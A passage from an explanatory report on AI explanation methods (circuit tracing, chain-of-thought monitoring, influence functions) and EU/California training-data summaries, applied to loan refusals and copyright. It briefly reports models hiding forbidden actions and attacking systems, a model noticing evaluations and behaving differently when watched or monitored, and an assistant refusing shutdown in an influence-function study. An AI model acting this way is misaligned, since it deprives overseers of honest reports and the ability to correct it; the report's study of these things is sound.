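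Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in 2024. They used 30 million features. Their method, which a companion paper called *Circuit Tracing* introduced, follows the steps from a prompt to one output:

1. Build a replacement model in which features take the place of the neurons in part of each layer.
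2. Run the prompt, copying from the original model the way it moves information between words, and add error terms wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the original's.
3. Draw a graph of which features act on which others and on the output.
4. Remove the connections that matter little and group features with similar meanings.
5. Return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

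The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, so a path in it may not exist in the model the public uses.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would first think of Texas and then of its capital. The model could have taken the same two steps, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

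The graph contained both routes. On one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for the idea of a capital to activate features that favour the word "Austin". The other went straight from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers then tested the two-step route in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

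The swap is strong evidence that the model used a representation of the state to find the capital. The model wrote no reasoning, so this is also a small, observable example of the silent reasoning that AISI measures.

An investigator could in principle do the same with a refusal, by finding the features that represent religion, suppressing them and seeing whether "refuse" became "approve". If a sentence in the file states Alice's religion, deleting it is simpler and just as informative. Suppressing features could be more useful when the information is scattered through the file. Her name, her address and her payments to a charity might each suggest her religion, and nobody could remove them all without changing the facts of her application. Suppressing the features leaves the file unchanged, but it gives a clear answer only if the investigator has found every feature that carries the information.

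### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from the successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas prompt has nine words and a one-word answer, whereas a loan file may have thousands of words and the decision may follow pages of reasoning. There is little reason to expect a higher success rate for loan decisions.

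The largest research groups have since moved away from the goal of a complete account. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that their team at Google DeepMind no longer focuses on ambitious reverse-engineering and now tries to solve particular safety problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

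Lindsey's reasons for the change of aim are more hopeful than the change may sound. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly. The company also has to investigate incidents in which its models attacked computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on finding which details of the situation led to the model's decision, which is also what Alice wants to know about her refusal.

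Some newer tools produce a quick reading instead of a full graph. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from 2026, turns the activity in a middle layer into words. A Jacobian is a table that records how one set of numbers responds to small changes in another. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a large body of text and uses the average as a fixed rule for translating that layer. Some positions produce noisy tables that make the average less accurate. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, largely discards the clusters that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary, like remarks at a lab meeting, but they have released the code and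 a public demonstration.

A lens of this kind might show a word for Alice's religion in the middle of the model's processing. That would not prove discrimination, because a model will probably represent a person's religion if the input mentions it, whether or not it affects the decision. To show that Alice's religion affected the decision, an investigator would still have to change the representation and see whether the output changes, as in the Dallas case.

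### A letter to the applicant

Neither a model's stated reasoning nor circuit tracing is good enough to support a refusal letter by itself. US law requires the real reasons, and European law requires an account of the principles "actually applied". If a model's stated reasoning mentions planted hints 70%, or even 90%, of the time, too many letters based on it would still omit what changed the decision. Circuit tracing fails on most prompts, requires access to the weights, and produces a graph that Alice could not read.

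The written reasoning can still reduce the work in the bank's own tests. If her file contains 200 details and the bank reruns the model 20 times for each, it needs 4,000 runs. If only five details appear in the reasoning, the bank can start with those, which takes 100 runs. It would then have to add tests for religion, ethnicity and other forbidden grounds, whether or not they appear in the reasoning.

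The bank may not have the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed suppliers' documentation in May 2026, reports that OpenAI gave its business customers summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic offered the full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, and provided nothing by default for its most advanced models. A summary may omit the decisive factor even when the full reasoning includes it.

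### Evidence in a dispute

If Alice contests the refusal, reasoning that includes her religion as a ground for it would be powerful evidence in her favour, but the absence of religion from the reasoning is only weak evidence for the bank. The less often religion appears in the model's reasoning when it has changed the decision, the weaker that evidence is.

Suppose that an arbitrator initially sees a 20% chance that religion changed the outcome. Let a be the rate at which the reasoning cites religion when it did, and assume that the reasoning never cites religion otherwise. If the reasoning says nothing about religion, the chance becomes

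0.2 × (1 − a) / [0.2 × (1 − a) + 0.8]

The chance falls to 7% with the average rate from Young's experiment, 69.7%. But in the experiment with paired loan files, the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that religion reversed. With that rate, the chance falls only to 18%, so the bank's clean record would hardly change the arbitrator's mind. The second rate is the better guide because it comes from loan decisions, although the rate for this bank's model could differ from both.

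Tracing a model's internal workings might help an expert witness explain a result already found by comparing paired files. If changing the religion stated in a file reversed the decision, a successful trace could indicate how. A failed trace should not be treated as evidence either way, because most traces fail. The expert would also need the model's weights, which the supplier of a closed model might refuse to provide.

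### A regulator's inquiry

A regulator can use both sources more freely than a bank or an arbitrator, because it needs leads as well as proof. It could search the model's stated reasoning in thousands of refusals for references to forbidden grounds. It could also plant hints in loan files to estimate how often this model acknowledges what influenced its loan decisions. The regulator could use that rate to judge how strongly a factor's absence from the reasoning suggests that it had no influence.

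*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers report such measurements. It divides monitoring into a sequence of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm, and assigns an indicator to each. If several indicators show problems, the earliest in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed. Korbak and colleagues had already asked developers to evaluate how well people can monitor their models' reasoning and to publish the results. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers file this information with the AI Office, the EU body that oversees those models.

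These reports deal mainly with dangerous behaviour by AI agents. A model could do well on them and still omit religion from its account of a loan decision, so a financial regulator would need its own tests. Tests also become less reliable as models grow more capable, because the models may suspect that they are being tested and behave differently. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching. A regulator would therefore do better to mix test applications with real ones in the bank's ordinary system than to question the model in a session that looks like an examination.

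## Tracing an output back to training data

Feature scores explain a decision in terms of the applicant's file, and circuit tracing explains it in terms of the finished model's internal workings. Those workings came from training data, and training-data attribution estimates which data caused a given output. Alice might ask which earlier borrowers' loans led the bank's model to refuse her, and a novelist might ask whether a language model could have written a certain paragraph without her books.

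### What would have happened without an item

"Caused" has a counterfactual meaning here. Suppose a developer trains a model on all its data, trains it again without one item, and compares the two models. The difference is the item's leave-one-out effect:

leave-one-out effect = loss on the output without the item − loss on the output with it

A higher loss means a less probable output, so a positive effect means that the item had made the output more likely.

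Measuring this effect for every item requires retraining the model once per item. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the OLMo 2 32B language model, from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 3.2 billion documents. Even if each retraining took only a day, retraining once per document would take almost nine million years of computing.

Chance also affects the result. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. If a model's output changes after a developer removes a novel and retrains, the change may be due to chance. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) points out that no method can attribute this variation to the data. It proposes fixing the starting weights and the data order, so that the question is about one specific model. This suits Alice, who wants to know about the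 model that refused her.

### Estimating the effect from the finished model

Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. The derivation uses gradients, which here are lists of slopes, one for each weight.

1. At the end of training, the average loss over all *N* items is at a minimum, so its slope is zero for every weight.
2. Each item pulls on the weights with a force given by the gradient of its own loss, g(item), and contributes 1/*N* of the average. Removing the item removes that pull.
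3. The weights then settle at a new minimum. How far they move depends on the curvature *H*, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights change. Dividing the missing pull by the curvature gives the movement, (1/*N*) × H⁻¹ g(item).
4. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the loss on the output, g(output), gives the change in that loss.

change in loss on the output ≈ (1/*N*) × g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(item)

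The factor 1/*N* suggests that one item among billions can never matter, but the curvature can cancel it. Imagine a lender's model that sorts borrowers into types and has one weight *w* for each type, its estimate of the chance of repayment. The loss on a past loan is ½(w − y)², where *y* is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 otherwise. Training sets *w* to the share of loans of that type that borrowers repaid. If *k* of the *N* loans are of Alice's type, the curvature for her weight is *k*/*N*, because the other loans have no bearing on it. Removing one loan therefore moves *w* by

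(1/*N*) × (*N*/*k*) × (w − y) = (w − y) / *k*

The size of the whole training set has dropped out, and what matters is how many other items bear on the same point.

| Loans of Alice's type | Estimated chance of repayment | Loans removed | Change by the formula | Change on retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000, of which 800,000 repaid | 80% | One repaid loan | −0.00002 points | −0.00002 points |
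| 4, of which 3 repaid | 75% | One repaid loan | −6.25 points | −8.3 points |
| 10, of which 7 repaid, including 5 copies of one record | 70% | One copy | −3 points | −3.3 points |
| The same 10 | 70% | All 5 copies | −15 points | −30 points |

A language model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France resembles the first row, since so many pages support it that losing one changes nothing. The name of a village's mayor, which may appear on only a few pages, resembles the second. Duplicated text is harder to score because each copy seems unimportant while the others remain, even though the text can matter a great deal. In the example, the five copies' scores add up to only half their true joint effect. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out more generally that the summed scores of documents do not equal the effect of the group.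 *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own study of grammar, where only removing a whole group of similar sentences might have a measurable effect.

In real networks, unlike this lender's model, many items affect every weight. The curvature becomes a table with a row and a column for each weight, so a model with eight billion weights would need 64 quintillion entries. Researchers use shortcuts, such as treating the network's layers as independent. The first step of the derivation also fails, because developers normally stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. In practice, the formula estimates how the finished model would respond to a small adjustment that keeps it close to its present behaviour, and retraining might give a different answer.

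### From shared words to shared themes

Until 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a network with more than 300 million weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to four Anthropic language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. They could search only a fraction of the training text, but usually scored at least 10 million passages.

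In one output they studied, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and used the words "continue existing". For the smallest model, the most influential training passages had little in common with the reply except some words. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, pleads with the crew to stay. The researchers saw the same shift from shared words to shared themes in mathematics, programming and role-play, and across languages.

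They also measured the influence of single passages on a reply. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. In the eight cases they plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence. But 1% of five million passages is 50,000, so an accurate list of the data that caused a reply would usually be very long.

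### Why a match is not a cause

The OLMoTrace tool uses much less computation. It compares a reply word for word with the model's full training set of 4.6 trillion tokens, using an index that sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow. A computer can then look up a phrase the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest stretches of the reply that also occur in the training set, keeps the most distinctive and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The process takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply.

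In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found ten documents with those words. Removing any one of them from the training data would probably not change the output, as in the first row of the table. In another example, the tool matched a calculation showing that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, which the model might have worked out without seeing it in training. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn readers not to treat the documents as causes of the reply, or even as evidence that it is true.

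Training text can also influence an output without closely matching its wording. The passage about Hal, for example, shares few words with the reply it influenced. In tests described in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in a piece of code broke the matching text into short fragments that many documents share. For longer pieces of code, the true source then no longer ranked first.

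A distinctive match shows a rightsholder that the words were in the training set. But only someone with the whole training set can search it, and most developers keep theirs private.

### Cost and accuracy at larger scale

Influence estimates are now feasible for much larger models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran them on a model with 110 billion weights using four specialised processors. With the same type of approximation as Grosse and colleagues, their software scored 5.6 passages of 512 tokens a second. At that rate, scoring OLMo's training set would take about 51 years on four processors, or less than three weeks on 4,000, which a large developer could afford. The developer might not have to repeat the work for each question. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) stored a compressed gradient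 for every passage in a training set of 160 billion tokens and reused it for thousands of questions.

Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave three models a short extra round of training on 512 passages, then repeated it 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. A correlation of 1 would mean that the influence scores ranked those 50 passages exactly by their real effects. The best correlation was 0.845 for GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, but only 0.633 for a model with seven billion, partly because the most accurate methods ran out of memory on it.

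One of those methods, MAGIC, works backwards through every step of training to calculate how each item affected the result. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on the last stage of training a model with two billion weights. When they removed random 1% portions of that stage's data, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the real outcomes, while older methods did no better than guessing. The test covered only a short final stage, however, and MAGIC needs a training run that can be repeated exactly.

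Facts are especially hard to trace. Chang and colleagues found that an ordinary keyword search was better than their influence method at finding passages that stated a fact. The influence method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the right answer after one more step of training on them. Many of these influential passages only mentioned a common name or a similar kind of fact.

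Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the scores by training small models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, then selecting the facts that only the full model had learned. Of the ten highest-scoring sentences for such a fact, at most 35% on average mentioned both things it connects, such as Paris and France. Many of the rest mentioned one of them and may have helped indirectly. The scores thus pointed to relevant text on average but were a poor guide to the source of a particular fact.

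Removing high-scoring data is a stricter test. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues in which dropping the 10% of documents that scored highest for toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppressing individual tokens during training worked much better, which suggests that whole documents were too coarse a unit.

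*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a more basic reason for doubt: a change in a model's weights does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) reverses the procedure by adjusting the model on the output and checking which training items it then predicts better or worse. The paper reports better results than earlier methods, but still calls finding the most influential data a "fundamental open problem".

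### Paying authors by score

If a company set aside $1 billion for the creators of its training data and divided it equally among 3.2 billion documents, each document would earn about 31 cents. *Content ARCs* (2025) suggests using attribution to direct the money to the creators whose work most influenced each output. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) designs such a contract for AI-generated music, combining a fixed licence fee with a royalty proportional to the creator's attribution score. The fixed fee gives creators some income regardless of the score, and both sides can gain if the scores become more precise.

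Duplication undermines that fairness. If two newspapers print the same agency report, each has a leave-one-out effect close to zero, even if the model needed at least one of them to learn the news. The Shapley value, used earlier to divide responsibility for a refusal between debt and credit history, can also divide responsibility for an output among training items. It averages each item's effect over many possible training sets, so identical copies get equal shares. Calculating it exactly would take even more retraining than calculating the leave-one-out effect.

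A company could also manipulate the scores. In the lender's model, a repaid loan's pull on the weight is 0.2 when the model predicts an 80% chance of repayment, but only 0.05 when it predicts 95%. Similarly, a book's pull weakens as the model learns it better, so extra training on the book can lower its author's score. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FU-AUTHOR* on a small model trained on 20 out-of-copyright books, treating 15 as the work of authors entitled to payment and five as free. Under an attribution method called TRAK, extra training on the authors' books cut their share of each dollar from 72 cents to 65. When the researchers also made the model partly forget the free books, the share fell to 26 cents, although another language model could then more easily recognise which book the output resembled.

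The larger cut came with a drop in the model's accuracy at predicting unseen text from the authors' books, from 68% to 48%. With a different attribution method, LoGra, the authors still received 60 cents. Keating and colleagues think a company could pass off both steps as ordinary training. That is more plausible for the extra training than for making a model forget books that are free to use.

Sindlinger and colleagues warn that inaccurate scores could lead to unfair payments. Random errors partly cancel out when a company adds up scores over millions of outputs, so using the scores to divide a fund among large catalogues is more reasonable than using them to decide what one author is owed for one paragraph. Errors from duplication and manipulation would not cancel, because they lower the same people's scores every time.

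Other schemes avoid estimating influence. Some music generators build each output from particular tracks and can record which ones they used. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) audited one such system and found that the system rarely reproduced training tracks missing from its records, but still recommends human review of important decisions. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) mentions legal scholars' proposals for a general payment for training on copyrighted works, or a lump sum based on the provider's revenue. These would set what the provider pays without tracing any output, though someone would still have to decide how to divide the money.

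### Answering an applicant

If Alice's bank uses a model trained on past loans, it may be able to retrain the model in hours without a particular loan and measure that loan's effect directly. But usually no single loan caused her refusal, because removing one from millions would barely change her predicted chance of default. European law requires the bank to tell her what principles it applied, and a list of the most influential loans would not do that. The list could also reveal other borrowers' private information.

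Alice might learn more by asking about a group of records. Suppose a debt collector wrongly reported 2,000 repaid loans as defaults, mostly for people with short credit histories. The bank could correct the records, retrain the model several times to allow for chance, and see whether she passes. If she passes in nearly every run, she has good grounds to contest the refusal, and she could never have found them in her own file. Influence scores could help the bank find such errors by showing which loans to check first, but the evidence would come from the retraining.

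A bank that uses another company's language model cannot do this, because the supplier has the training data and retraining would cost far too much. The supplier could calculate influence scores for the refusal, and an investigator might take notice if the highest-scoring passages disparaged people of Alice's religion. Even then, comparing paired files would be cheaper and would test the decision itself.

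## Public summaries of training data and what they reveal

Tracing an output back to its sources usually requires the training set, and few developers let outsiders search theirs. The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Anyone can read these summaries without permission or technical expertise, but they may be too general for a novelist to find out whether a model was trained on her books.

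### From datasheets to legal duties

Researchers proposed such documents well before lawmakers did. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like those that manufacturers supply with electronic components. It would describe the dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, describe finished models in a similar way, including how well they work for different groups of people, but many developers don't write them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) cites a study of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in which only 44.2% of the models had a card.

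Writing a datasheet requires knowing what is in the dataset, and nobody knows that for billions of web pages. In 2021, Emily Bender, Gebru and colleagues called this problem "documentation debt" and advised developers to collect only as much data as they could document. Training sets have grown enormously since then. The new laws do not limit their size and require only a general description of the data.

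### Which questions each level of disclosure can answer

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish five levels of disclosure:

- **1a, dataset information:** a description of the data, such as its size, its sources and whether it includes personal information.
- **1b, supply chain information:** how the developer got the data, including licences, vendors and the pay of the people who labelled it.
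- **2a, membership access:** a yes or no to anyone who asks whether a given document is in the training set.
- **2b, subset access:** part of the data, such as a sample.
- **2c, full access:** all the data used for at least one component of training or testing.

Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on her blog needs level 2a disclosure, which no current policy requires, according to Shen and colleagues. California requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information, but not whose information it is.

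Judging whether the data represent a population requires level 2b or 2c. The sample can be small if it is random. If 2% of the documents in a training set are in Polish, a random sample of 10,000 will usually put the share within 0.3 percentage points of the truth, even if the full set has billions. A handful of examples chosen by the developer would not help. A description might give the share of Polish text, but neither EU nor Californian law requires developers to publish that figure. Shen and colleagues add that even a representative training set does not guarantee an unbiased model, and that a developer can compensate for a skewed training set by giving some items more weight during training.

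For copyright, again, only level 2a helps an individual author. California requires developers to state whether their datasets include copyrighted material. Since copyright arises as soon as someone creates a work, the answer for almost any large collection of web text is yes, and the novelist learns nothing about her books from it.

A membership query, which asks whether a particular work was in the training data, needs a definition of a match. A search for exact wording would miss a translation or close paraphrase of a novel. Shen and colleagues point to experiments in which language models reproduced passages even though their training data contained no fragment of the original wording, so a model's output can't establish whether a work was in the data either.

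The lack of membership information has come up in *Like Company v Google*, the first case on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's Court of Justice, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026). Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, objected to Google's use of its articles in the Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar, the Court's adviser in the case, concluded that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on those articles. He therefore considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible. He accepted the questions about the chatbot's answers, because the chatbot had presumably used the articles to produce them. The publisher's special right covers online uses of press publications, and Szpunar also found that training is not such a use, so a membership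 query might not have saved the publisher's case on training. His opinion does not bind the Court.

### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act obliges every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The form comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, which the Commission issued in July 2025 after consulting more than 430 organisations and individuals. The template applies to models placed on the EU market from 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. A summary has to cover every stage of training but can leave out material that a model looks up while answering a question, such as the articles in the *Like Company* case.

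The form begins with the provider, the model, the date of the latest data and the languages covered. For each type of content, the provider then ticks one of three size bands:

| Content | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
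| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

These bands are very wide. The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000, and the highest includes both the K2 models' 22 trillion tokens and DeepSeek's 32 trillion. The provider also describes the kinds of content in general terms, but does not have to give their proportions.

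The provider must name and link to each "large" dataset that anyone can download for free. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used to train the model, so at most 33 text datasets can qualify. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 novels comes to about 27 billion tokens, so the provider could leave it unnamed and describe it only in general terms, as with other datasets below the threshold.

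**Licensed and other private datasets.** For data licensed from rightsholders, the provider states only that it has licensing agreements and which types of content they cover. The Commission reasons that these rightsholders already know their data is being used because they signed the agreements. The provider must name a private dataset from another supplier if the public already knows about it, and otherwise must give only a general description.

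The provider must name its crawlers, the programs that visit web pages and copy them, and say when they ran. It must also explain how they treat paywalls and instructions not to copy, and describe the kinds of site they visited. Finally, it must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. A small company can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Suppose a developer took text from 20 million domains. Its list would name two million of them, and would probably leave out a novelist's own website with a few sample chapters. If someone had posted her novel on a large document-sharing site, the list would include that site, but she could not tell from the site's name that her book was there. The list also leaves out sites whose pages the developer got only through a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, because such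 a collection counts as a public dataset.

The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they took content from a domain that is not on the list. This would amount to a membership query about websites instead of works, but compliance is voluntary.

**User data, synthetic data and other sources.** The provider states whether it trained on people's conversations with the model or on data from its other products, and names those products. If other AI models generated training data, the provider names those on the market and gives information about the rest. A final field covers everything else, such as material the provider scanned or paid people to write.

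**Processing.** In the last part, the provider explains how it respected rightsholders' refusals to let others mine their work and how it removed illegal content. It does not have to explain how it selected data to make the model more capable, which the Commission treats as commercially sensitive.

The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It does not check whether individual works were used to train a model.

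### What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market.

| Field | OpenAI's answer | What a reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Highest band for text, images, audio and video | Whether the text came to 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion |
| Large public datasets | Text from Common Crawl | Which of the archive's many releases OpenAI used, and how much of each it kept |
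| Licensed data | Neither yes nor no, but "Other", with a note about partnerships | Which partners' content went into training |
| Other private datasets | Yes, for all four types of content | Who supplied them, or what they contain beyond "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Crawled websites | A crawler called GPTBot, from about March 2013 to May 2026, and a list of kinds of site | The name of a single site |
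| User data | Use of products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to privacy settings | How much of it OpenAI used |
| Synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models | How much they generated |
| Other sources | Tasks that OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals created | Which professions, and how many tasks |

Some of these gaps come from the template, which doesn't call for exact quantities or the names of licensing partners. But it does call for a list of domain names, in the format "example.com", and OpenAI instead gives categories such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services.

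Two other answers could mislead a reader. OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it had used people's interactions with the model, presumably because GPT-6 Astra had not yet been released. In the next answer, it says it may have used ChatGPT conversations. A ChatGPT user who read only the first answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had ruled out using their conversations. The field on crawling covers work by the provider or on its behalf, but OpenAI does not explain who collected the material from 2013, more than a year before it was founded in December 2015.

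Suppose the novelist reads the whole document. She can't tell from it whether OpenAI ever had her books, or whether they came through Common Crawl, a smaller public dataset, a deal with her publisher, a private supplier or a document-sharing site. She does learn that she can tell GPTBot not to copy her own website, though this won't affect copies of her work elsewhere, and that OpenAI excluded some websites known for piracy, using a US government list as a guide.

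Other readers get more out of the document. A ChatGPT user can find the setting that keeps future conversations out of training. A company that builds on the model learns that some of its training data came from older OpenAI models, whose mistakes it may have picked up. The document also clearly improves on what OpenAI used to publish. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the European think tank Open Future, quotes in full the single sentence that OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5's training data in August 2025.

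### Grading the summaries

Blankvoort and Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz, of Mozilla, turned the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives a contact address or identifies its public datasets. A summary scores 1, 0.5 or 0 on each question, and more important questions count for more. The results produce one grade for transparency (how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is) and another for usefulness (how easily people can find and understand it).

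In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller or more open developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
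| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

When asked whether it had trained Phi-4 on public data, Microsoft answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that if small developers can publish a summary, well-funded companies can too.

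The grading treats optional fields as compulsory, so a provider can lose marks without breaking the law. It also ignores questions that don't apply, which helps companies with little to declare. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, and the template calls for almost no information about such data, so Bria's high marks do not mean that its summary reveals much about the training set. The evaluators also judged usefulness themselves, without observing rightsholders trying to use the documents.

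The number of summaries grew quickly as the date approached when the AI Office could start imposing fines. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, counts 39 summaries, grades 38 of them, and judges that another 20 models should have had one but did not. Most got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No provider listed the sites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without saying which version, and because each version covers a different period, nobody could look up which pages a model might have learned from. The summaries were also hard to find, and the lab came across some of them by accident.

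By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's running table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries, with 46 judged missing. Of the 64 the lab had graded, six, all from European developers, received an A or A+ for transparency. No model from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta did better than C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

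### Disclosure from one release to the next

Other studies look beyond the EU form to everything that developers publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that disclosure had declined. It asked 100 questions about each of 13 companies, including 20 about training data: 12 on how the company acquired it, three on how the company processed it and five on what it contained. Overall scores ranged from 14, for xAI and the image company Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. IBM's result suggests that a large commercial developer can disclose much more than most do, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers. The index concludes that scores mostly reflect how much priority a company gives to transparency.

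Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, asked whether developers keep up their disclosures when they release a new version. They applied 24 of the index's questions, all about the first and longest stage of training, to the technical reports and other official documents for 41 model releases from 17 families. The average score was 8.9 out of 24. Models whose developers also shared code and data, or enough information to rebuild them, averaged 16.1, and those whose developers shared little beyond the weights averaged 5.2. Much of that gap results from the study's design, because several questions are about code and data.

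In 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same model family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. The total score can also hide the loss of particular information. Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and gave the share of each. For Llama 3.1, it explained its data processing much better but did not go back to naming the sources in that detail, so a researcher could only guess at them from the first report.

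The releases gave basic facts far more often than the details an outsider would need to judge the data. Thirty-seven of the 41 adequately stated the amount of data, but only two adequately described its mix of languages and only three its mix of subjects. None fully described how much the training data overlapped with the tests used to measure the model's abilities, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved the test problems or remembered the answers.

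Islam and Zaman used a language model to make the first pass through the documents, and both checked every score. Because this check began from existing scores, the study doesn't measure how often two people working independently would agree. A zero means only that the documents didn't meet the full standard, as some developers had published part of the information.

### What the Commission has done

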